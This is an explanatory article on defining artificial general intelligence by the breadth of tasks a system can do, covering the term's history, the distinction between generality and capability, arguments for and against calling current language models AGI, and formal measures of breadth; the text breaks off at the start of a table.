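# Defining artificial general intelligence by the breadth of tasks a system can do

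## What does "artificial general intelligence" mean, and where did the term come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term for artificial intelligence that can do many different kinds of task, as a person can, instead of one. Most current definitions also set a standard that the system must meet. *AGI*, a briefing by the AI evaluation organisation METR, gives the usual definition: a hypothetical system that would match or exceed human abilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. Some people leave out the standard and define AGI by generality alone. By their definition, a system is AGI to the extent that it can do many things, and AI is already part of the way there. People use the term in company announcements, investment pitches and government strategies, often without saying which meaning they intend.

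### Narrow AI and its opposite

Narrow AI is built for one task or a small family of tasks. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) asked in *Universal Intelligence* what would happen if the rules of chess changed. Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers modified it. Kasparov could apply most of what he knows about planning and threats to the new game. Deep Blue could not adapt even to a small change, because its ability consists of a procedure that its programmers fitted to one set of rules.

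By contrast, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can attempt many tasks, though its developers also train it on only one, predicting the next word in a passage of text. Anyone with access to the finished model can ask it to translate a letter, explain a tax rule, write a short program or play a game whose rules they have just made up. It will attempt all of these with no further engineering, though it may play the invented game badly. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, an article of September 2026, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, explains this range to Musser. He says that predicting words well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and that once a model has these, the set of things one can ask of it "becomes open-ended". Whether a system is narrow therefore depends on the range of things it can do after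 training, not on the number of tasks it was trained on.

### Where the term came from

The goal of building a machine with general intelligence is older than the term "artificial general intelligence". John McCarthy and three colleagues coined "artificial intelligence" in a proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College, where they conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. The linguist Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, regards the phrase as a marketing term from the start, used to group unrelated research problems. McCarthy and his colleagues didn't need the word "general" because their goal already included it. Researchers needed a second term decades later, when the field's most famous successes were systems that each did one task.

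The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud (1997), *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which asked what would happen to the military balance if states acquired self-copying machines and computers that could stand in for human minds. Gubrud used "advanced AGI" to mean systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could take over almost any part of industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His examples include organising a mine or a factory, piloting an aircraft and planning a battle. The systems would not have to resemble the brain or be conscious. Gubrud cared about whether they could replace people because he thought this would remove a limit on how fast a country can arm, since people get tired, make mistakes and resist being herded into senseless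 wars.

Few AI researchers seem to have noticed the paper, and a second group arrived at the same term independently. Goertzel recalled in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011) that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and were struggling to find a title. Their working title was "Real AI". Goertzel knew this would annoy people because, as he put it in an account published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense". He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later wrote *Universal Intelligence* with Marcus Hutter, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence".

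The futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured a rival term, "strong AI". Goertzel objected that its opposite, "weak", was the wrong word for a chess computer like Deep Blue. He also objected that philosophers already used "strong AI" for the thesis, named by John Searle, that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" had the further advantage of recalling the g factor, psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

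Peter Voss, another researcher in that circle, instead recalls that he, Goertzel and Legg chose the term together (*Origin of the Term AGI*, 2019). The two accounts also differ on when the book came out, which Goertzel gives as 2005 and Voss as 2007. Goertzel's account is probably more reliable on who first suggested the term, because he credits someone else when he could have claimed the credit himself.

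The name also implied criticism of other AI research. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that it caught on among researchers who thought projects like Deep Blue had distracted the field from its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, took it as "a pejorative". In her view, it divided researchers into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time on limited aims, although some of those aims, such as getting computers to play games, later advanced the whole field. Goertzel himself had a reservation about the word "general". He wrote that no real system will ever be totally general, because every system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. Some systems can still be more general than others, so generality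 is a matter of degree.

Legg and Hutter's *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) defined intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and *Universal Intelligence* developed the idea at greater length a year later. An agent is anything that acts, and "environments" covers every situation, task or problem it might face. Legg and Hutter distilled the phrase from psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and then turned it into a formula. Although it defines intelligence and not AGI, it matters to the history of AGI because it makes breadth a part of intelligence, so that a system which excels in one setting and fails everywhere else has very little of it. It also contains no human benchmark. Gubrud's machines had to rival the brain, whereas Legg and Hutter treated intelligence as a matter of degree, with no threshold.

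### How the meaning drifted

Early writers on generally intelligent machines assumed that the machines would handle physical tasks. Gubrud described systems that would run mines. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1970 that machines would soon be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. A later test, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's house and make a pot of coffee.

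Mitchell writes in Scientific American that AGI stopped including physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. The term came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then of whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. The METR briefing quotes Gubrud's definition, which covers work in mines and battles, but reserves the term for AI that could do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even on difficult projects that last for months. Dropping physical tasks removed what machines were worst at, so a system could come closer to being AGI without gaining any new ability.

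The term's meaning also drifted a second way, towards ability beyond the human level. Early definitions allowed for such ability but did not require it. Gubrud's wording, for example, was "rival or surpass". Goertzel fully expected machines to overtake people, and calls the human level "an arbitrary point". A machine clearly beyond that level had a separate name. In December 1997, a month after Gubrud's paper, the philosopher Bostrom (1997) defined a "superintelligence" as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

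Many people have since merged AGI and superintelligence. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that people who say "AGI" now often mean superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious or has a soul. Gubrud had explicitly set consciousness aside, and Goertzel had avoided the term "strong AI" partly to stay out of that argument. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from Marine Corps University, uses both "AGI" and "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in every relevant domain. A machine that only equalled people at everything would not be AGI under that definition.

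"Superintelligence" has also become ambiguous. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that made "Super Intelligence" the US government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). In official US usage, the word therefore no longer implies any particular level of ability. More than two months later, some agencies were still writing "AI", and Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that people were still unsure what the new term meant.

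### Generality and capability

Much of the confusion comes from conflating generality with capability, though a system can have either without the other. Generality, or breadth, is how many different kinds of task a system can do. Capability, or depth, is how well it does a given task.

| | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A chess program that beginners can beat | Deep Blue |
| **General** | The first large language models | A system that does nearly all office work at an expert's level |

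A pocket calculator, like Deep Blue, is narrow and strong, since it is far better than any person at arithmetic and can do nothing else. Musser's example of the reverse is the early language models, which were "barely articulate" but general. Legg and Hutter describe an even simpler general and weak system, a program that records what it observed, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats whatever brought the most reward. It masters nothing but learns easy patterns in almost any setting, so it ranks above Deep Blue on their measure. That ranking reflects the weight they give to breadth, and someone who needed to win a game of chess would reverse it. People disagree about whether any existing system is both general and strong. OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived or was imminent with its model Astra.

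"Generality" has other senses. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) list eight notions of it in machine learning and observe that most papers leave the word undefined even where their argument depends on it. The most important difference is between being able to do many tasks now and being able to learn any task. *Artificial general intelligence*, a reference page from the engineers' professional association IEEE, stresses the second, the ability to learn new skills efficiently and apply knowledge from one setting in another. A system could do many tasks but be poor at learning new ones if its developers had trained it on examples of nearly everything.

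Capability is harder to summarise than the table suggests, because a real system's level varies from task to task. AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, an unevenness called jaggedness. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar observation in 1988, that tasks easy for people tend to be hard for machines, and vice versa. For example, computers do complicated mathematics easily, but most robots cannot fold laundry or turn a doorknob. This observation, known as Moravec's paradox, is about machines in general, while jaggedness describes a single system, which may be uneven even across tasks that involve no physical work.

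People's abilities are uneven as well. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, points out that young children are fast, flexible learners and poor long-term planners, and that the first trait gets in the way of the second. But people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. This pattern is the basis for the g factor, though some psychologists dispute that g reflects a single underlying ability. Examiners rely on the pattern when they infer from a bar exam that someone can probably practise law. The inference is much less safe for a machine. Mitchell warns that a model that matches a person's exam score can't necessarily do what that person could go on to do.

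### Two kinds of definition, and two camps

A breadth definition counts a system as AGI to the degree that it can do many different tasks. A threshold definition instead requires the system to pass a stated line, usually human level on most or all tasks. OpenAI's charter, for example, refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Jaggedness makes such a line hard to apply, because a system may be well past it on some tasks and well short of it on others.

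Breadth definitions are usually also deflationary, in that they keep the word AGI but drop the idea that it marks a momentous event. Under such a definition, calling a system AGI describes its range of abilities and implies nothing about jobs, economic growth or danger. A view can reject a single arrival date without being deflationary. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time", but a person can believe that and still expect the technology to remake the economy.

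Two camps will have opposite complaints about such a definition. One expects sufficiently capable AI to transform the economy or endanger humanity on a scale without recent precedent. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, belongs to this camp, and Giella quotes him warning against a "handover" of society to AI. Sceptics doubt that current AI is generally intelligent, that AGI is near on any demanding definition, or that the idea is coherent. On coherence, Gopnik says there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", and *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) calls the term "a vague signifier".

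## What is claimed when AGI is defined as doing many tasks?

People who use the breadth definition usually argue that AGI, in their sense, already exists. Put together from several writers, the argument has four steps:

1. The word "general" entered the name as the opposite of "narrow", so it refers to the range of things a system can do.
2. Large language models can do an open-ended range of tasks that nobody built them for separately.
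3. Range comes in degrees, and no point on the scale is special.
4. Systems with a wide range are therefore already AGI to some degree.

The factual claims about language models are well supported. The weakest part of the argument is the inference that a system with some generality is AGI, which depends on how one chooses to use the term "AGI".

### "General" as the opposite of "narrow"

In *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, the novelist and programmer Robin Sloan (2026) proposes to settle the dispute by reading the term plainly, with "General" as the key word. He lists famous earlier systems, including AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Each did only what its developers had trained it to do, sometimes spectacularly. Language models are not limited in this way, so Sloan thinks "general" describes them.

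The history supports him only in part. Goertzel's circle did choose "general" to contrast with narrow AI, but they and Gubrud also had at least human-level ability in mind. Most early users took the term to mean a wide range and a high level of ability together. Keeping only the range is a legitimate revision of the term, but the term's origin doesn't require it.

### Tasks that nobody built the model for

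Until about 2020, getting a language model to do a new task well usually meant fine-tuning it, which is further training on thousands or more examples of that task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3, at the time by far the largest model of its type, and gave it new tasks without further training. They described each task in text and included no worked examples, one, or typically 10 to 100. They tested the model on over two dozen datasets and on several tasks that its training text was unlikely to contain, such as using an unfamiliar word in a sentence after seeing its definition once.

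Sloan dates the arrival of AGI to this paper because GPT-3 did better on a wide range of language tasks than models trained for those tasks. That overstates the result. Given examples, GPT-3 answered 71.2% of the questions in a trivia test, level with the best fine-tuned models working without reference material. On a test of answering questions in conversation, it scored 85 out of 100, while the best systems scored above 90. It struggled to judge whether one statement follows from another. Brown and colleagues wrote only that it was "sometimes" competitive with models trained for the tasks. This only slightly weakens the argument, which depends on GPT-3 having done many tasks without separate training, whether or not it did them better than other models.

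Three years later, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig pointed to a much wider range. They listed five ways in which models had become general: the topics they cover, the tasks they perform, the kinds of input they handle (text, images, sound), the languages they use, and "instructability", the ability to do a new task from a description or a few examples. They considered instructability especially important. One of their example tasks was to produce "equiantonyms", pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "love" and "hate". They argued that a system trained on a long list of chosen tasks would still be narrow, because it could do only what its engineers had foreseen.

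In his September 2026 conversation with Musser, Agüera y Arcas explains why training on text produces such a range by calling language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. The term echoes computer science, where a problem is "complete" for a class of problems if a solution to it would give solutions to all the others. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he says. In an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, he says that LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, changed his mind in 2021. LaMDA was "really dumb" by current standards, but it could write a short working function that was not in its training data, analyse a poem, and explain why a joke was funny.

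The claim that mastering language opens up every other task is false of people. Some people who lose the ability to speak or understand words through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no clean division between linguistic ability and reasoning. But he grants that their abilities are uneven and that they still lack long-term memory, even though they can now take in far more text at once. Sloan adds that they still have no access to the physical world. Models can now call on other programs to make up for some weaknesses, so language at least gives them access to many further tasks, which is enough for the breadth argument.

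### Degrees of breadth

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that the scale has no special points. They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter defined intelligence, by how many kinds of goals a system can use information to achieve, and in how many settings. Even the simplest system that uses information to pursue a goal achieves some goals in some settings, and no finite system achieves every goal in every setting, so every system falls between these extremes.

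To set a threshold for AGI, someone would have to list the kinds of task, decide how much each one matters, score the system on all of them and combine the scores. A system might score 3.56 under one scheme and very differently under another that is about as plausible. In their view, using the human level as the threshold doesn't avoid this problem, since apes presumably have general intelligence too and nobody uses them as the standard.

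People on both sides of the dispute about whether current AI is AGI accept that any line is arbitrary. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that AI already has human-level intelligence in a Nature comment of February 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their admission that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". Benjamin Todd answers no in *Do we already have AGI?*, but he also calls the choice of line "ultimately" arbitrary. He adds that the human level is a natural place for it, and a line doesn't have to be natural to be useful.

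Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are less consistent. They want a "multidimensional scorecard" instead of a yes or no, and they say that better tests show general intelligence to be continuous, but they also say there is a "meaningful discontinuity" between narrow and general systems. Perhaps they mean that following instructions differs in kind from being trained for each task. But the ability to follow instructions also seems to come in degrees. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of increasing size, and on most tasks the ability to work from instructions and examples improved fairly smoothly with size.

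Breadth has many dimensions, which also complicates the phrase "AGI to some degree", since the phrase suggests a single quantity. A system that can do everything another can, and more, is plainly more general. But this test can't rank a chatbot that writes in forty languages against a robot that cooks, cleans and mends clothes, because neither can do everything the other can. Ranking them requires deciding which tasks to count and how much weight to give each, as does any attempt to measure breadth.

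### From "general to some degree" to "AGI"

The lack of a natural cutoff on a scale doesn't show that everything on the scale deserves the name. No exact height separates tall people from the rest, but a five-foot man has some height without being even slightly tall. Likewise, someone can agree that language models have a great deal of generality and still deny that they are AGI. The breadth definition rules out that denial only by stipulating that "AGI" names the whole scale, not just its upper part.

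The drawback is that the term then excludes almost nothing. Deep Blue counts as AGI to a very slight degree, although people coined the term for the kind of system Deep Blue was not. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that every intelligence is narrow in some ways and general to some degree, and they conclude that we should abandon the whole sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. Their argument therefore supports the breadth definition's account of generality but gives no reason to keep the word AGI.

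Chen and his co-authors instead argue from clear cases. People have general intelligence and a pocket calculator lacks it, however good it is at sums, and we can judge a new system by these examples without an exact boundary. This makes the term vague in the way "tall" is vague, and lets them say that general intelligence has arrived without adding "to some degree". They rely mostly on the comparison with people in place of a threshold. A blog post on their comment, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects that they shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The change matters because many people who would grant a chatbot some general intelligence, in the everyday sense, understand AGI as a system that equals people at nearly everything.

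Sloan imagines showing the models of 2026 to the GPT-3 researchers just after they published in 2020, and he has no doubt that they would have called them AGI. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, gives this guess some support. According to The Decoder, he says he would probably have used the word if he had seen today's models seven years earlier. But he adds that they still can't learn from experience or make real breakthroughs. A researcher in 2020 might reasonably have expected those abilities to arrive with the rest. Finding that they didn't is a reason to change one's verdict, and doing so need not be moving the goalposts.

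### Versions that add a minimum of competence

The pure version of the definition counts only breadth. Agüera y Arcas comes closest to it in his 2026 statement, where he dates AGI to the first language models even though they were weak. Sloan is nearly as permissive. His rule of thumb is that if you are distinguishing between kinds of generality, the system is AGI.

Even the pure version, which sets no threshold for the system as a whole, needs a standard for what counts as doing each task. A program that printed random letters would respond to every request, but nobody would say it could do every task. A lower standard gives a longer list of tasks the system can do.

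Other versions ask for more. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that models "perform competently" on new tasks and had crossed "a threshold" that earlier systems never reached. Chen and his co-authors require depth as well as breadth. Johnson, in the University of California's account of their comment, describes three tiers of evidence:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a study from March 2025, people took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time.
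- **Expert level:** gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people achieve.

They judge that the best models have reached the first two. Their version sets a fairly high standard of capability but no exact cut-off.

The post *AGI is Here*, published in February 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, shows how easily a threshold can re-enter the definition. It appeared a little over two weeks after the release of the models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, and gives four criteria for AGI. The system must be able to think, including in novel ways, to plan actions nobody has envisioned before, and to achieve goals, including intermediate ones it sets for itself. It must also be "flexible enough to meaningfully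 attempt most tasks a human can".

Only the last criterion concerns breadth, and it contains both a quantity ("most") and a human benchmark. The post calls the result "minimum viable AGI", after the business term for the most basic product worth releasing. It also says that earlier models were worse on all four criteria, which made it harder to claim they had crossed "the AGI threshold". Minimum viable AGI is therefore a threshold definition, with a low threshold. Under the pure version, there would have been nothing to announce that February, because two new models would only have been somewhat more general than the last ones.

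Once a definition sets a threshold, people can disagree about where it should be. One commenter replied that AGI "can't have exceptions", so failing at a single computer task that a typical person can do would make a system narrow. Another repeated the philosopher Toby Ord's comparison to walking up a mountain into cloud. The walkers can't say at which step they entered the cloud, and the exact step hardly matters, but at some point they need to rope themselves together.

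### What the definition does not claim

The breadth definition does not require consciousness. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argue that no one knows how to test for it, and that no finding about it would change how well a system does any task.

The definition also doesn't require autonomy. Chen and his co-authors compare language models with the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as giving accurate answers only when asked, and they count such an oracle as intelligent. Will Conner, commenting at Daily Nous, objected that general intelligence plausibly includes forming new goals when the situation changes. Someone who uses the pure version can easily accept this, because a system that never acts unprompted can't do some tasks, such as running a shop for a year, and is less general to that extent.

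The same reply works for physical tasks, where Chen and his co-authors have more difficulty. They point out that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent, and they think requiring a body is biased towards humans. But as another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed, they start from a definition based on humans, which requires a system to do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. If some of those tasks involve controlling a body, their definition also requires a body.

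The definition does not require expert skill, although some versions cite it as evidence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said in 2023 that models which passed law and medical exams were not fully qualified to be lawyers or doctors, because developers often tune a model to the kinds of questions on the test, but they still called these models general.

### Is a model only a bundle of narrow skills?

A model that does a thousand tasks because its training data contained examples of each one might be a thousand narrow systems combined. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) explains this worry. When a person plays chess well, we can infer a general ability to learn, because nobody is born knowing chess. We can't make the same inference about a machine, because its developers can give it as much skill as they like through training data or built-in knowledge. Testing more tasks doesn't help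 if the developers know the tasks in advance. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin gave a more extreme example in the discussion at Daily Nous. A table listing a good reply to every possible typed message would pass any test conducted by keyboard, yet have no intelligence. Maudlin says the table would be too large for the visible universe, but he uses it only to show that outputs alone can't settle whether a system is intelligent. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, uses the real example of pigeons trained to pick out photographs of people. The pigeons could do the same with photographs they had never seen, but that doesn't show that they could reason abstractly about anything else.

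Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject any requirement about how a system must work inside. They argue that passing a good test should be enough, and that a bad test should be changed. Someone who holds the breadth definition can therefore accept that a big enough bundle of narrow programs would be AGI, because the definition covers only what a system can do. This position is consistent, though the word "intelligence" then adds very little to the definition.

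In practice, it matters more how a system handles a task outside the bundle. A model that solves an invented puzzle from its description may have worked it out afresh, which no fixed list of skills would allow, or recognised it as a variant of one in its training data. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether GPT-3 learned tasks afresh or recognised them, and called the issue important. Either process could give a system great range, but they differ in how far that range extends beyond familiar kinds of task, and counting familiar tasks can't distinguish them. Sloan concedes part of the point when he contrasts the "immediate generality" of the models with the "eventual generality" of a diligent human, who may start more slowly but solves unfamiliar puzzles in the end.

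### Are people general?

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, denies that general intelligence exists. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said in remarks reported by Fast Company (2025). He thinks we overlook the problems we can't solve because we can't imagine them.

*Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes a thought experiment of LeCun's in which a surgeon cuts the roughly one million nerve fibres that run from each of an infant's eyes to the brain, then reconnects them in a random but fixed order. All the information would still reach the brain, and a fully general learner would handle the new order as well as the old. LeCun is sure that a person would never learn to see as well with the new order, because the visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture.

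*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026), makes a similar point with chess. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best human player in history, but he is bad at the game compared with ordinary chess software. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In his view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

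The answer is right about all possible problems, but most of those interest no one. A problem picked at random from all mathematically possible ones would have no pattern to learn, whereas the world is full of patterns. Chollet also distinguishes generality, which he ties to the range of human experience, from universality, which he does not consider a reasonable goal for AI. Goldfeder and colleagues call this limited sense of "general" a contradiction in terms, but people ordinarily use the word this way, as when they call a hospital "general" even though it doesn't treat every disease.

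The objection therefore barely affects the pure breadth definition. If generality comes in degrees, people have a lot of it but not all of it, and so may machines. The objection is a bigger problem for Chen and his co-authors, who conclude that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". If LeCun were right that humans have no general intelligence, this conclusion would give no reason to think that language models have any. They recognise this, and say that they assume people have general intelligence and set the contrary view aside.

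## How can the breadth of a system's abilities be measured?

Researchers have proposed measures of breadth that range from a formula covering every task a computer could simulate to a battery of tests borrowed from psychology. The measures differ in which tasks they count, how much weight they give each one and what standard they set for success. These choices can reverse the ranking of two systems even if neither system's abilities change.

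### A worked example

Suppose that two systems take the same five tests, each marked out of 100. System A scores 95, 95, 95, 10 and 10, while system B scores 60 on every test. B looks broader, since A can hardly do two of the tasks at all, but simple ways of putting a number on that impression disagree:

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 61 | 60 |
| Tasks passed, with a pass mark of 50 | 3 | 5 |
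| Tasks passed, with a pass mark of 70 | 3 | 0 |
| Mean score after splitting the first task into three | 70.7 | 60 |
| Mean score after merging the first three tasks into one | 38.3 | 60 |

With a pass mark of 50, system B passes every task and seems much more general than system A. At a pass mark of 70, A still passes the same tasks as before, but B passes none.

The mean needs no pass mark, but it depends on how the examiner divides up the tasks. If the first test is of writing, the examiner could replace it with separate tests of letters, reports and stories. If each system scores the same on all three as it did on the original test, A's mean rises to 70.7, because five of its seven scores are now 95, and B's stays at 60. If the examiner instead treats A's three strong tasks as one, A's mean falls to 38.3.

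Splitting a task in this way gives it more weight. A's mean is higher than B's whenever the tasks A is good at carry more than about 59% of the total weight, and in the original test they carry 60%. A therefore leads by one point because the examiner picked three tasks that suit A and two that don't.

There is no natural rule for what counts as one task. Translating from French and translating from German could be two tasks or one. Chatbots will therefore seem extremely general or extremely narrow depending on whether the list of tasks covers every pair of languages or every household chore.

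### Counting every possible task

Legg and Hutter avoid choosing between tasks by including all of them. They turned their definition of intelligence, which rests on achieving goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **π** (pi) is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
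- **μ** (mu) is an environment, which is a task together with its scoring. After each action it gives the agent an observation and a reward.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that pay out a total reward of no more than 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a random string of the same length almost always needs a very long program.
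- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- **Υ** (upsilon) is the result, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

One of Legg and Hutter's examples of an environment is a game in which someone repeatedly tosses two coins and the player wins by guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is always to guess one. If they are heavily biased, a good learner will notice after a while and change its guess. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, problem or test fits this pattern of actions, observations and rewards.

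An agent that spends its first 80 rounds exploring may be far behind another agent after 100 rounds and ahead after 1,000, so which one is better depends on when the test ends. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward each environment can give, and how much quick success counts relative to slow success depends on whether the environment gives that reward early or late.

Legg and Hutter could not weight all environments equally in their measure of intelligence, because there are infinitely many. They gave simpler ones more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A five-term polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Because simple environments count for more in the formula, an agent that assumes the world is simple does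 well on average.

The weights fall quickly as complexity rises. An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with 30 bits about one in a billion. Deep Blue therefore scores very low. It earns a very high reward at chess, but chess is complex enough to have a small weight, and Deep Blue earns little reward anywhere else.

Splitting a task can't change an agent's score here, because every variant of every task is already in the sum. But the weights still depend on a choice, because K, the length of the shortest program that describes a task, depends on the "reference machine" that runs the program (roughly, the programming language). On a machine with the rules of chess built in, a very short program could describe chess, and Deep Blue would score much higher. Legg and Hutter answer that changing the machine alters any complexity by at most a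 fixed number of bits, and that this number is small for reasonable machines. But the weights are exponential, so even a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) lists this dependence as one of two problems with the measure. The other is its bias towards agents that do well in simple environments, even though almost all environments are complex.

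The formula is also impossible to apply exactly, because no program can compute K for every input. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls it "only a theoretical definition" that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Even in theory, it combines breadth and depth into one number. An agent that earns full reward in half of the environments, by weight, and nothing in the rest gets the same score as one that earns half the reward in every environment. The formula therefore can't show this difference between A and B.

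### How success falls off with difficulty

Hernández-Orallo and four co-authors try to separate the two. They start from a problem's difficulty, which differs from its complexity. Legg and Hutter point out that an enormously complex environment can still be easy, for instance if it gives the agent full reward whatever it does.

According to Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, a fully general agent is one that can do all tasks up to some level of difficulty. They compare two agents that each solve 15 of 24 problems, which are divided into six groups of four. On their account, the second agent is more general because it reliably solves the easy problems and fails the hard ones, while the first is erratic at every level of difficulty and fails every problem from one of the four subject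 areas. Measuring generality by the variation in scores between groups would give the opposite ranking. The first agent's scores vary little, since it solves something in every group, while the second agent fails two groups completely.

To turn this into a measure, they plot the agent's average success, ψ(h), against difficulty, h. Success is a proportion between 0 and 1. They then calculate four quantities:

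- **capability** = ∫ ψ(h) dh, the area under the curve
- **M** = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh, the same area with success on harder problems counting for more
- **spread** = √(2M − capability²)
- **generality** = 1 / spread

Capability shows how far up the scale of difficulty the agent gets on average. The formula for spread compares the agent with an ideal one that has the same capability but solves everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond it. For that ideal agent, 2M equals capability squared, so the spread is zero and the generality is infinite. An agent that misses easy problems and solves harder ones instead has a larger M and a larger spread. Three imaginary systems, tested on difficulties from 0 to 10, show the effect:

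| System | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Solves half of the problems at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Solves nothing up to difficulty 5 and everything harder | 5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

All three solve half of the problems, so a mean can't distinguish them, but the metric can. The metric is also useful in practice because it reflects how predictable a system is. If a highly general system solves one problem, we can expect it to solve any easier one.

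Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the metric to people, animals and machines. In one test, 48 people and 12 computer programs completed series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some difficult series but failed simpler ones with a different kind of pattern. Among 496 people who solved mazes, generality (rescaled to run from −1 to 1) was almost uncorrelated with capability (0.03). On a set of tasks designed to compare people and machines, simple learning programs had about the same capability as people but higher generality.

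The results depend on having a good measure of difficulty, and there is often more than one candidate. In an analysis of 419 programs that identify species of iris from the size of their petals and sepals, a type of decision tree was the most general by one measure of difficulty, and a support vector machine was the most general by another. Comparing a translation with a chess problem would require a scale of difficulty that covers both, which is much harder to construct than one for irises.

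The metric measures breadth only within the test. A chess program that solved every chess problem up to some difficulty and none beyond it would have infinite generality on a test of only chess problems. Its narrowness would show only if the test included easy problems of other kinds. The metric is therefore a good measure of how evenly a system performs over a range of tasks, but the examiner has to choose that range.

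### Comparing systems with people

Another approach uses people as the measuring stick. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, set out, classifies systems by performance and generality. Shane Legg is one of the authors. The examples in the grid are their own and describe AI as it was in 2023 and early 2024:

| Level | Performance | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
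|---|---|---|---|
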